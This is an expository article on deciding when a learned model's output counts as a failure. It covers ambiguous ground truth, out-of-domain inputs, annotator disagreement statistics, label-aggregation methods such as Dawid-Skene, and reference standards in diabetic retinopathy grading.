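# Ambiguous Ground Truth and Out-of-Domain Inputs in Judging Whether a Learned Model Has Failed

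## What has to be settled before an output counts as a failure

Developers build a machine learning model from examples, which are inputs paired with answers. A training procedure adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs resemble those answers. The model can then handle new inputs, for example by naming the object in a photograph or estimating whether a scan shows a tumour. The model fails when its output departs from what people required of it. Often people can check this by looking up the right answer. But the people who supply the answers sometimes disagree, some inputs support more than one answer, and some inputs fall outside anything the developers had in mind. In these cases, nobody can call an output a failure until someone has settled what the model had to do and on which inputs it had to do it.

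### Failure in ordinary engineering

A widely used definition of failure comes from dependability engineering, the study of whether users can justifiably trust a system. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) distinguish a system's function, which is what people intend it to do, from its service, which is its behaviour as users perceive it. Service is correct when it implements the function, and a failure is the event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Faults can lie dormant, and many errors never reach the outside of the system.

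This definition judges failure against the function, which the written specification only describes. If a payroll program correctly follows a specification that has the wrong rounding rule, the service still fails. Avižienis and colleagues call the cause a specification fault, and they note that people may recognise the failure only afterwards, from its consequences. They accept that, as a result, failures can be "subjective and disputable" and may take judgement to identify.

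Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) applies the idea before anything has gone wrong. Reliability engineers developed it in the late 1950s for military equipment. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) sets out a version in which analysts define the system, diagram how its parts depend on one another, and list every way each part could fail, called its failure modes. For each mode, they record the probable causes and trace the effects on the part itself, the next level up and the whole system. They then assign a severity, from Category I (death or the loss of the weapon system) to Category IV (an unscheduled repair), and record how an operator would notice the failure and what design change would remove it. A checklist of typical conditions helps them be thorough: operating too early, failing to operate on time,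 operating intermittently, failing to stop, losing output, and giving degraded output.

A valve that must close within two seconds of a signal might close without a signal, stay open, or take five seconds to close. The five-second closure is a failure only because the requirement sets a two-second limit. A Department of Defense standard required contractors to state what constitutes a failure "in terms of performance parameters and allowable limits" for each specified output, and analysts then derived the failure modes from the stated requirements. That standard excluded software. A later international standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), covers hardware, software and processes that include human action, so it does not exclude learned models. But analysts still need a statement of the function, which is hard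 to obtain for a learned model.

### Labelled data in place of a specification

Aviation engineers normally write requirements for every layer of a design. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, describe machine learning as a new paradigm because a learning algorithm infers the intended behaviour from data, without anyone specifying and programming it. For example, people called annotators mark the pedestrians in thousands of images, and no one writes a rule that separates a pedestrian from a lamp post. The labelled examples therefore replace much of the requirements document. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe a stage of development at which engineers create datasets "sufficient to encode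 the requirements".

The labelling instructions are most of what remains in writing, and they are often weak. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), which concerns automated driving, finds that annotation requirements directly shape what a system learns but are poorly defined. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) reports that contradictory or unclear guidelines lead annotators to apply the same rule differently. One practitioner quoted there remarks that manufacturers' requirements may not reach their suppliers directly. Practitioners' accounts show that these problems occur, but not how many wrong outputs they cause. One proposed remedy is to treat the instructions as a specification in their own right. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) offers a card on which the parties negotiate what the labels should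 capture, and a template for specifying how to label each scenario.

Reliability engineers who work on AI also lack an agreed definition of failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) list this first among the challenges in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They say a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a stated operational envelope (the intended users, inputs and conditions) and documented evidence. Their version of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) for AI systems includes label noise (errors in the labels) among the training data problems that can cause failures.

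That entry is correct but incomplete, because labels also have a role in training, which has no counterpart in the valve. The two-second figure came from outside the valve, whereas a learned model's training and test labels often come from the same kind of annotator following the same instructions. Hodge and colleagues recommend separate datasets for training and verification, which guards against a model that has merely memorised its answers but not against a mistake in the shared instructions. Such a mistake enters both datasets, and the test then counts as correct an output that a user would call wrong.

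### Four things that a verdict needs

To call an output a failure, someone has to specify an input, a reference answer, a rule for comparing the output with that answer, and a domain, meaning the set of inputs on which the model had to be right.

The input has to be specified, even if it seems obvious. A scan alone and a scan with the patient's history are different inputs, and a doctor might reach a diagnosis from the scan and history together that nobody could reach from the scan alone.

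The reference answer is the output against which people judge the model's output. Practitioners often call it "ground truth" or a "gold label", which can make it sound more certain than it is, since it may be one annotator's opinion. When several annotators label the same input, the label distribution is the share of them who chose each label, written P(c|x) for label c and input x. If seven people out of ten label an animal in a photograph "dog" and three label it "wolf", then P(dog|x) is 0.7 and P(wolf|x) is 0.3. The same notation can also stand for the probabilities that an ideally informed expert would assign, which we cannot observe directly by surveying annotators. An input is ambiguous when even that expert would leave more than one label possible. The labels from ten annotators only estimate those probabilities, and the annotators' disagreement may come from carelessness rather than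 ambiguity.

Suppose the model answers "wolf". For the same photograph and labels, whether this is a failure depends on the scoring rule. It is a failure if the rule requires an exact match with the majority label, but correct if the rule accepts any label chosen by at least a quarter of the annotators. A third rule could compare the model's probabilities with the share of annotators who chose each label. Under that rule, a model that put 99% on "dog" could score worse than one that put 60% on it, although both rank the majority label first.

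Engineers call the declared conditions under which a system is designed to work its operational design domain, or ODD. These conditions can include weather, speed, region or type of patient. Large systems can have several ODDs, one for each layer of the design. Hodge and colleagues build the ODD from descriptions of the environment and the system, and they warn against assuming that safety guarantees hold beyond it. An input outside the ODD is out of domain. An input unlike the training data is out of distribution, and it may be inside or outside the ODD.

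Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference between out-of-domain and out-of-distribution inputs with a traffic-sign detector in a car built for the European market. A Chinese sign is out of domain, since nobody promised that the detector would read it. A rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images is out of distribution but still inside the domain, so the detector was required to read it. A third sign is one the model failed to learn because the developers tuned the training for the highest overall score. Hodge and colleagues also class this sign as out of distribution relative to the model, although the cause is how the developers built the model and not a shortage of data. A driver who saw the detector misread all three signs could not tell from the errors alone which case each sign belonged to.

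An invalid input is one to which none of the task's labels apply, such as a photograph of a cat given to a program that reads handwritten digits. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) point out in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* that some researchers instead call an input invalid when it is unlike the training data, even if it clearly belongs to one class, and that others apply the word to edge cases. A published error rate on "invalid inputs" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

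### Uncertainty that more data would remove

A model's uncertainty is called epistemic when it comes from insufficient learning, and aleatoric when it is inherent in the task because the input does not contain the answer. According to Weiss and colleagues, epistemic uncertainty comes mainly from inputs poorly represented in training, and better training may remove it. Ambiguous inputs produce aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however good the model becomes.

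*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data removes and aleatoric uncertainty as the kind that remains. It describes uncertainty that no amount of data from the conditions of deployment would reduce, but that a single sample from elsewhere would remove, and proposes treating this as a separate category. Collecting more data is therefore sound advice only if the new data come from the right place. For example, ten thousand more scans of patients without implants may not improve a model's performance on patients who have them.

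The other half of the shorthand is also unreliable. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, what counts as irreducible depends on the definitions and the class of models considered. If an analyst fits a straight line to points that lie on a curve, some error remains however many points there are. One school of thought calls this error aleatoric because no straight line can remove it, while another disagrees because a curve would. This disagreement affects how failures are judged, because calling an error inherent in the input excuses the model. Anyone who offers that excuse should say whether a different model would have done better on the same input, or whether only a different input, such as a second scan from another angle, could have resolved the ambiguity.

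### One diagnostic system, three difficult images

Weiss and colleagues give an example in which these distinctions lead to different actions. A medical system uses ultrasound images to determine whether a patient has a particular type of cancer. It receives three images that it cannot handle normally.

One image shows an implant. Few images in the training set contained implants, so the input is out of distribution, and the network may treat the implant as evidence about the cancer. A human expert would not make that mistake, so the system should pass the image to an expert, whose label is more reliable than the network's prediction. Developers can then add the labelled image to the training data to improve the next version.

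Another image looks like those in the training set but is truly ambiguous, because it does not contain enough information to decide whether the patient has cancer. An expert asked for a definite label would have to guess, and adding that guess to the training data would not make similar images any easier to decide. A probability would help, since the patient can use it in deciding about further tests or treatment. Weiss and colleagues consider this case particularly realistic because decisions in AI-guided healthcare typically rest on probabilistic predictions. However, they say such a prediction deserves trust only if the input is in distribution. For example, a predicted probability of 40% for the patient with the implant might reflect only the implant.

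The last image is not an ultrasound, so no diagnosis is right for it, and a probability of cancer would be as meaningless as a definite answer. The system should raise an alert instead of making a prediction.

A definite diagnosis would be a poor output for all three images, but for different reasons. An expert can supply a usable reference answer for the patient with the implant, so the system's output can be compared with it as usual, provided that the declared domain includes patients with implants. No one could derive a single reference answer from the undecidable scan. If a later biopsy finds cancer, an output of "no cancer" was false, but whether it was a failure depends on whether the system had to predict the biopsy result or report what the scan supports. The only acceptable output for the image that is not an ultrasound is a refusal, which the system can give only if its designers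 made refusal a possible output.

It is hard to tell such cases apart automatically, because a model may be unsure in all of them. Weiss and colleagues ran an off-the-shelf classifier on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They then inspected the 300 images whose predictions had the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. They found only 18 that they thought might be ambiguous. The other 282 included invalid images and ordinary digits that the classifier could not identify with confidence. They acknowledge that the selection was subjective, so 18 is a rough figure, but a high-entropy prediction did not mean that the image was ambiguous.

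### Where the error may belong

An unwelcome output can come from an error in the model, the specification or the domain boundary. The error is in the model when the input was inside the declared domain, the reference answer was sound, the comparison was fair and the output was still wrong. The rare European sign is such a case, even though the remedy may be more data. The error is in the specification when the model reproduced what its labels and instructions specified, but these were mistaken or contradictory, as with the payroll program. The error is in the boundary when the declared domain left out conditions that the system was certain to encounter, or included conditions that did not belong in it.

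It can be hard to tell whether a component was used outside its intended domain or the domain was specified incorrectly. Kaakai and colleagues describe a learned component for use during take-off, with a declared domain that stops at Mach 0.4. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed that speed while taking off. If the designers meant to exclude cargo aircraft, the component was never required to give correct outputs at Mach 0.45, and the mistake was installing it in such an aircraft. If they meant to include them, a requirement was missing and the domain should have extended to about Mach 0.5. The speed and the output are the same in both cases, so only evidence of what the designers intended can settle which one applies.

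## Why annotators disagree and how ambiguity is told apart from labelling error

Most reference answers for learned models come from annotators, who often label the same input differently. One annotator may have made a mistake, the input may support both labels, or the annotators may disagree about what a label means. Anyone judging a model needs to know which of these happened, because a model whose answer differs from a mistaken label may be right. Choosing the less popular of two defensible labels is also not the same kind of error as choosing an indefensible one.

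### Three sources of disagreement

Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, trace disagreement to the annotator, the data and the context.

The annotator matters most when labels depend on opinions or values. Two people can read the same post under the same instructions and disagree about whether it is hate speech. Age, gender, education and cultural background explain only some of these differences.

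Annotators may disagree because an input has several readings. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where the grammar doesn't settle whether the bird or the cage can talk.

Basile and colleagues use "context" to mean the circumstances in which someone assigns a label. The same annotator may give different answers on different days, sometimes only because her attention slipped.

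This list covers only tasks that are properly defined and carried out. Unclear labelling instructions are another cause of disagreement. Basile and colleagues also point out that annotators disagree on tasks that seem objective, such as marking parts of speech or deciding which words in a text refer to the same thing.

### When an input is truly ambiguous

Weiss and colleagues define an input x as truly ambiguous if and only if P(c|x) > 0 for more than one class c. Here P(c|x) is an ideal expert's probability for class c, not the share of annotators who chose it.

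The same notation distinguishes ambiguity from several things that resemble it. A label is wrong for an input if its probability is zero, and an input is invalid if every label has a probability of zero. Low confidence is a property of a model, so the digit classifier described earlier could be unsure about ordinary digits. Every classifier also has a decision frontier, the set of inputs where its prediction switches from one class to another. Retraining the model moves the frontier but does not change which inputs are ambiguous.

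Votes are an imperfect guide to whether a label's probability is above zero. *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) describes a picture of a frog that two annotators labelled as a horse or a deer, although it was apparently easy to classify. Counting every label with at least one vote as possible would make this picture ambiguous. If annotators make mistakes on 2% of labels, an image with 50 labels has a 64% chance of receiving at least one mistaken vote. Small samples can also miss real ambiguity, since a label with a true probability of 10% has a 35% chance of getting no votes from ten annotators. To infer ambiguity from votes, researchers therefore need many labels per input and an estimate of how often annotators make mistakes.

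### What agreement statistics measure

Developers often check how far annotators agree before they rely on a set of labels. The raw percentage can mislead, because two people who label at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two annotators, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each used every label as often as they actually did but ignored the items.

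Suppose two annotators label 100 photographs. Both say "dog" for 60 and "wolf" for 20, and they differ on the other 20, ten in each direction. Their observed agreement, p_o, is therefore 0.80. Each uses "dog" 70 times and "wolf" 30 times, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52, which means the annotators achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

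Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is rare. Suppose two doctors read the same 100 scans and each reports a tumour in three of them, but they never pick the same scan. They agree on 94% of the scans, but their kappa is slightly below zero because they would be expected to agree slightly more often by chance.

Kappa measures only agreement between annotators, so two annotators who follow the same mistaken instruction to label huskies as wolves can reach a kappa of 1 with every husky mislabelled. Ambiguous photographs and hurried annotators can produce the same low kappa, so a low value does not identify the cause of the disagreement.

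Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, used a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, which works even when some annotators skip some items. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. They analysed answers to five questions about 300 TikTok posts connected with a German state election. Alpha was 0.81 for whether a post was political, 0.48 for whether it was intolerant and 0.38 for whether it encouraged reflection. They treated questions below a conventional threshold of 0.667 as ambiguous or subjective. That is plausible for intolerance, but labelling errors also lower alpha, so a low value alone cannot show it. They also applied the threshold to each question as a whole, so the "disagreement" group included posts that everyone found intolerant as well as the disputed ones.

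Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, point out that researchers reason in a circle when they take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective, then use that subjectivity to decide how much of the disagreement is legitimate. Avoiding this requires evidence other than the amount of disagreement.

### Estimating one true label from many votes

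Developers who need a single label per item often take the majority vote, which gives careful and careless annotators the same weight. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed an alternative that estimates the true labels and the annotators' reliability together. They proposed it for estimating patients' true responses from recorded answers. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the method a workhorse of crowdsourcing, the practice of hiring many people online for small tasks.

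The method starts with an estimate of the true labels, such as each item's vote shares. From this estimate it calculates how common each label is overall and how often each annotator makes each kind of error. If 40 photographs currently count as wolves and an annotator called ten of them dogs, her rate of saying "dog" for a wolf is 10/40, or 0.25. A photograph that is 70% likely to be a wolf counts as 0.7 of a wolf. A table of these rates for one annotator is called a confusion matrix.

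It then uses the error rates to estimate the labels again. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the calculation, which in slightly different notation is:

P(true label is k) ∝ π_k × θ_1(z_1|k) × θ_2(z_2|k) × … × θ_M(z_M|k)

The term π_k is the share of items whose true label is k, z_m is the label annotator m gave this item, and θ_m(z_m|k) is the probability that annotator m gives label z_m when the true label is k. The method then recalculates the error rates from the new label estimates and repeats both calculations until the estimates converge.

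This procedure can favour a label that only a minority of annotators chose. Suppose dogs and wolves are equally common, two annotators are each right 60% of the time, and a third is right 95% of the time. The two less accurate annotators say "dog" and the third says "wolf". The score for "dog" is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.009, and the score for "wolf" is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.076. The procedure gives "wolf" a probability of about 89%.

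These results depend on strong assumptions. Annotators must make their errors independently of one another given an item's true label, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains. Each annotator's error rates must also be the same for every item in a class, so the method does not account for a blurred photograph being harder to label. The most important assumption here is that every item has exactly one true label.

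An ambiguous item breaks that last assumption, and extra annotators then make the result worse. Suppose that 100 annotators, whom the method rates as 80% accurate, split 60 to 40 between "dog" and "wolf" on a photograph that supports both. Each vote multiplies the odds in favour of its label by 0.8/0.2, or 4, so the 20 surplus votes for "dog" give odds of 4^20, or about a trillion, to one. This follows from the assumptions, but it expresses near certainty that "dog" is the single true label when both labels are possible, so it is not an estimate of P(c|x). The method also counts the 40 "wolf" votes as errors, which lowers those annotators' weight on other photographs.

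An extension called GLAD accounts for how difficult each item is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* gives the probability of a correct label in GLAD as 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the item is. When β is close to zero, even an able annotator is right only about half the time, so a split vote is weaker evidence of the annotators' ability. But GLAD still assumes that each item has one true label, so it would treat an ambiguous photograph as a hard one.

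Researchers still use the original method, sometimes with annotators that are not people. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses it to combine the labels of two language models, starting from 400 human labels. The assumption that annotators make mistakes independently is doubtful here, because models that learned from similar text may make the same mistake, and the calculation would count their agreement as evidence that the label is correct.

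### Collecting dozens of labels for each item

Five labels per item are too few to show whether a split vote reflects a real division of opinion. Two datasets, published in 2019 and 2020, contain many more per item.

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, created CIFAR-10H by collecting labels for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories such as frog, deer and ship. They recruited 2,571 people online, and each person labelled 200 images. An obvious image appeared every 20 trials as a check, and the researchers excluded 14 people who scored below 75% on these images. This left 511,400 labels, or about 51 per image.

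CIFAR-10H uses images from CIFAR-10 partly because they measure only 32 by 32 pixels. People rarely disagree about sharp photographs of distinct categories, so sharper images would have needed many more labels to show any variation. Much of the uncertainty in CIFAR-10H therefore comes from the low resolution, and a sharper photograph of the same object might remove it.

Peterson and colleagues then trained eight kinds of neural network, once on the usual single labels and once on the full distributions of human labels. Training on the distributions raised average accuracy from 49.4% to 51.4% on images quite unlike the training data, and from 83.5% to 84.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. These gains are small, but Peterson and colleagues also compared other ways of spreading probability over several labels. They concluded that the benefit came from the human pattern of confusion, such as which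 frogs people sometimes mistake for deer.

*Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) argues that even 51 votes can hide ambiguity, because each person could give only one label. If all 51 people think an image is 60% likely to show a deer and 40% likely to show a horse, each will answer "deer", and the votes will show perfect agreement. The paper proposes asking each annotator for probabilities instead. Models trained on 6,200 such answers for 1,000 images performed about as well as models trained on CIFAR-10H labels, which took roughly 8.5 times as many annotators.

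The other large collection concerns natural language inference (NLI), in which an annotator reads a short text and a statement and decides whether the text makes the statement definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items. Nie and colleagues took 3,113 of the items from two standard collections, SNLI and MNLI, picking those on which only three of the five original annotators had chosen the majority label. The other 1,532 came from a related task about which of two events better explains a story.

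Among the already disputed items that Nie and colleagues relabelled, the new majority differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. These changes affect 3.8% and 5.1% of the full sets, which have about 10,000 items each. Those figures exclude any changes that relabelling the remaining items might have produced.

Two items show why the extra labels were useful. The five original annotators split three to two for entailment on both, but the new annotators nearly agreed on one and divided evenly on the other. In the first, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Of the new annotators, 93 chose neutral and seven chose entailment. In the second, a person glides with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. The new annotators split 50 to 50 between entailment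 and neutral.

### Is the disagreement signal or carelessness?

Basile and colleagues oppose removing disagreement from datasets because, they say, doing so discards information and hides the true nature of the task. Sceptics can reply that some disagreement comes from carelessness, so keeping it preserves mistakes. Both sides can be right about the same dataset, so it is useful to distinguish informative disagreement from labelling error.

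Researchers can measure carelessness by testing annotators on items with clear answers. Nie and colleagues first collected easy items on which more than 95% of 50 annotators had agreed. New annotators had to answer five of these correctly before starting, and about 40% of those who took the NLI test failed. Easy items then made up a tenth of the real work, and the researchers blocked anyone whose accuracy on them fell below 75% or who got four in a row wrong. The annotators' average accuracy on the easy items levelled off at about 92%.

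An error rate of about 8% cannot turn a clear item into a 50–50 split, so carelessness is a poor explanation for the split on the parachute item. It could explain all seven entailment votes on the headphones item, though. The comparison is imperfect because people probably make more mistakes on difficult items.

Another approach is to look for patterns across items. Annotators who agree elsewhere split over an ambiguous sentence, whereas a careless annotator disagrees with the others on nearly every item. The CrowdTruth method, described in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018), uses this difference. It scores each worker's agreement with other workers and with the pooled labels, and removes workers whose scores fall outside the normal range for the task. To discourage laziness, it also requires a written explanation from workers who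 say that none of the labels applies, which is often the quickest answer. But the method could also remove a careful annotator who consistently applies a different standard, such as the only person in the group who recognises a particular insult.

Asking the same annotator twice can also help separate ambiguity from error. Gruber and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, which can make even one person's answers vary, from subjectivity, where people may disagree with each other but each answer consistently. An annotator who repeats a minority answer a month later probably did not click on it by accident. Changed answers may be due to carelessness or an ambiguous item, and the annotator's record on easy items can help show which.

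### Asking annotators for their reasons

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, combined repeated judgment with written reasons. Four annotators labelled 500 items from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI. They could choose more than one label per item and wrote a one-sentence reason for each choice, producing 1,933 label-reason pairs. At least a month later, the same four people reviewed all the pairs, including their own, without seeing who had written them. Each person judged whether the reason in each pair made sense for the label, for a total of 7,732 judgments. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the people who chose it approved their own reason on review.

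One text says that newspapers might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each preprint, and four annotators judged whether it supports the statement that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two chose neutral because the text gives no maximum price, and all four accepted their reasons on review. One chose entailment with a reason that merely restated the price, and everyone rejected it, including its author. The fourth chose contradiction because the text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5, but rejected this reason on review. Contradiction is therefore an error by the study's definition, although two of the other three annotators accepted the reason for it.

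The annotators originally gave the 500 items 878 distinct labels, about 1.8 per item. By the study's definition, 129 of these (15%) were errors. The remaining labels averaged 1.5 per item, so much of the disagreement remained after people had withdrawn their own mistakes. Requiring approval from peers instead would reject 236 labels (27%), so the measured error rate depends heavily on whose approval counts. Neither error rate applies to ordinary datasets, because the items came from a collection chosen for disagreement.

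Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 before the review to 0.50 after annotators withdrew some of their own labels, and to 0.69 after peers rejected labels. Part of this increase comes from the procedure, since the labels that peers reject are often ones they did not choose themselves. Annotators can also misjudge their own labels, by defending a mistake or by giving up a sound label after reading three reasons for a different one.

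Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested how well vote counts reveal errors. They had several methods rank the labels from most to least suspicious and counted the errors in each method's top 100. Ranking by the three peers' approvals found 47, and OpenAI's 2023 language model GPT-4 found 46 when it could read the reasons. Ranking by the four annotators' own votes found 42, and ranking by the votes of the 100 ChaosNLI annotators found 35, whereas a random ranking would find about 15. A low vote count is therefore a useful warning of error, but more than half of the top 100 labels in both vote rankings were not errors by the study's definition.

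Chew and colleagues reanalysed the same data to find out how much of the disagreement came from the items and how much from the annotators. When they counted any departure from the consensus label as an error, the odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items. This result is partly circular, because they used the annotations to identify which items were ambiguous. When they instead counted a label as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items. Carelessness is a poor explanation for this pattern, since annotators departed from the consensus more often on ambiguous items but were also more likely to stand by their answers.

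Chew and colleagues then modelled the chance that a given reviewer would approve a given label. If everyone were aiming at a single truth, differences between items should explain most of the variation. The estimated standard deviation was 0.97 across items, 1.08 across reviewers and 0.48 across labeller-reviewer pairs. They conclude that several stable viewpoints describe this dataset better than one shared truth.

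These numbers support that conclusion only weakly. The items varied almost as much as the reviewers, and there were only four reviewers. A reviewer who approves nearly everything may be lenient rather than reading the sentences differently. The effect of particular pairs is better evidence of shared interpretations, but it is smaller. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two people may keep agreeing because they use the same shortcut or learned from the same examples, and they describe their test as evidence for legitimate variation, not proof of it.

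### Predicting who will choose which label

If annotators disagreed only because of random slips, knowing who they were would not help predict their labels. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on this point. It reports the third edition of the Learning With Disagreements competition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. The organisers supplied four datasets: sarcasm ratings, irony judgments in nine languages, ratings of whether two questions meant the same thing, and VariErr NLI. For each item, teams could predict the distribution of labels, each annotator's label, or both.

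The best system for predicting individual annotators' labels on VariErr NLI had an error rate of 0.124, compared with 0.345 for a baseline that always gave the most frequent answer. The gap was much smaller for irony, at 0.289 against 0.316, and only the winning team beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin. Annotators' past labels were often more useful than their demographic information. The team that ranked first overall gained a lot from examples of each person's earlier labels and almost nothing from demographics, though a team with a different kind of model did benefit from knowing nationality and ethnicity. The three teams that best predicted individual annotators' labels also derived their label distributions from those predictions.

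Individual annotators were therefore partly predictable, which suggests that random slips don't explain all of their disagreement. But a system could also predict labels by learning an annotator's habits, such as choosing "neutral" whenever a sentence is long. The leading systems on VariErr NLI used the annotators' written reasons as well as the sentences. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so it is unclear how well the systems would predict labels from new annotators.

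The competition also used only the first round of VariErr NLI, before the annotators reviewed their reasons. Its reference answers therefore include the labels that annotators later withdrew, so a system with a perfect score would have reproduced those mistakes along with the legitimate disagreements.

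## Who fixes the reference answer

When annotators disagree, someone has to decide which answer counts as correct. A developer might take the majority view, convene a panel of experts, wait for a biopsy, apply a written policy, follow a regulator's standard or ask the people the output affects. The same output can be correct under one of these methods and a failure under another. Each method also leaves some mistakes undetected, because comparing outputs with a reference answer can't reveal an error in that answer.

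Much depends on whether anyone can later check the reference answer against a fact. A laboratory can examine tissue and show that every radiologist who read a scan was wrong about a tumour. No comparable examination can show whether a chatbot's remark was offensive, so people can only replace a disputed answer with another person's judgment or the result of a different rule.

### Majority votes

A majority vote defines the correct answer as the one that most annotators chose. This filters out mistakes that only one annotator made and shows where a model departs from common opinion. However, it cannot reveal a mistake that most annotators share, and it lowers the score of a model that avoids that mistake.

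Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, measured how often a majority of doctors makes such mistakes. They studied diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause vision loss. Doctors grade it from photographs of the back of the eye as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative (the most advanced stage). Three retina specialists graded 1,813 usable photographs independently, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

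The specialists eventually agreed that 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease. Their majority grade before the discussion had missed 25 of these (11.9%), including 22 that the majority had graded as showing no retinopathy. The majority had graded only ten photographs as moderate or worse that the specialists later placed lower. Voting still helped, since the majority detected 88% of the 210 cases, while each specialist alone had detected between 74% and 82%.

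Disagreement was also more common when the patient was ill. *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists* describes three specialists in Poland who graded 670 eyes without extra training in the task. Nearly all the cases they all agreed on were healthy. They disagreed about severity for 34 of the 36 patients whose final grade was worse than mild. A high rate of agreement across a whole screening programme may therefore be a poor measure of agreement on the patients for whom the reference answer matters most.

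### Expert panels

In adjudication, experts review a disagreement and settle on one answer, which then counts as correct by definition. This is slower than voting, but it lets an expert who would have been outvoted point out a detail the others overlooked.

Krause and colleagues scored the same models against both the specialists' majority grades and their adjudicated grades. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen photograph with the disease than to a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the results for detecting moderate or worse disease.

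| Model | AUC against the majority | AUC against the adjudicated grades |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Earlier model with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Full new model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The earlier model therefore looked slightly better against the majority than against the panel, and the improvement from the earlier model to the full one looked smaller (0.034 instead of 0.044). The difference was larger for detecting mild or worse disease, where sharper images seemed to add only about one percentage point against the majority but raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated grades.

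A likely explanation is microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are an early sign of the disease. A microaneurysm could occupy a pixel or less in the earlier model's small images and about seven pixels in the sharper ones. If a model using the sharper images found a microaneurysm that most of the doctors had missed, scoring against the majority answer would count the correct detection as a false alarm. Krause and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. But when they compared the panel's grades with the majority view of three general ophthalmologists, missed microaneurysms accounted for 69 of the 193 disagreements.

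Krause and colleagues also credit adjudication with producing a better model, but their evidence for this is weaker. They used adjudicated grades for about 0.2% of the development images, to choose settings such as image resolution. The full model also had more training images and a different architecture, so its higher score can't be attributed to adjudication alone. Their comparison between the model and individual specialists has another weakness, because the specialists had helped write the answers they were scored against.

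Some of the panel's discussions corrected oversights, such as mistaking dust on a camera lens for a microaneurysm. Others settled where one grade ended and the next began. For example, the specialists found that the standard definitions did not determine whether a photograph with numerous haemorrhages showed moderate or severe disease. Many of their disagreements disappeared once they agreed on more precise definitions. Nobody had overlooked anything in those cases, and a different panel might have drawn the line elsewhere.

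The same study used different referral criteria for two sets of photographs. To detect swelling at the centre of the retina, the specialists looked for fatty deposits called hard exudates nearby. In the photographs used to choose the model's settings, a deposit within two disc diameters of the centre was a reason to refer the patient (a disc diameter is the width of the spot where the optic nerve enters the eye). In the test photographs, the limit was one disc diameter. A deposit one and a half disc diameters away was therefore a reason for referral only in the first set.

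A panel cannot reveal a mistake that all its members make, and they can all make the same mistake when the input lacks the necessary information. Krause and colleagues acknowledge that diagnosing the swelling properly generally takes stereoscopic images or a scan of the retina's layers, so three careful doctors could agree on a diagnosis from a flat photograph and still be wrong.

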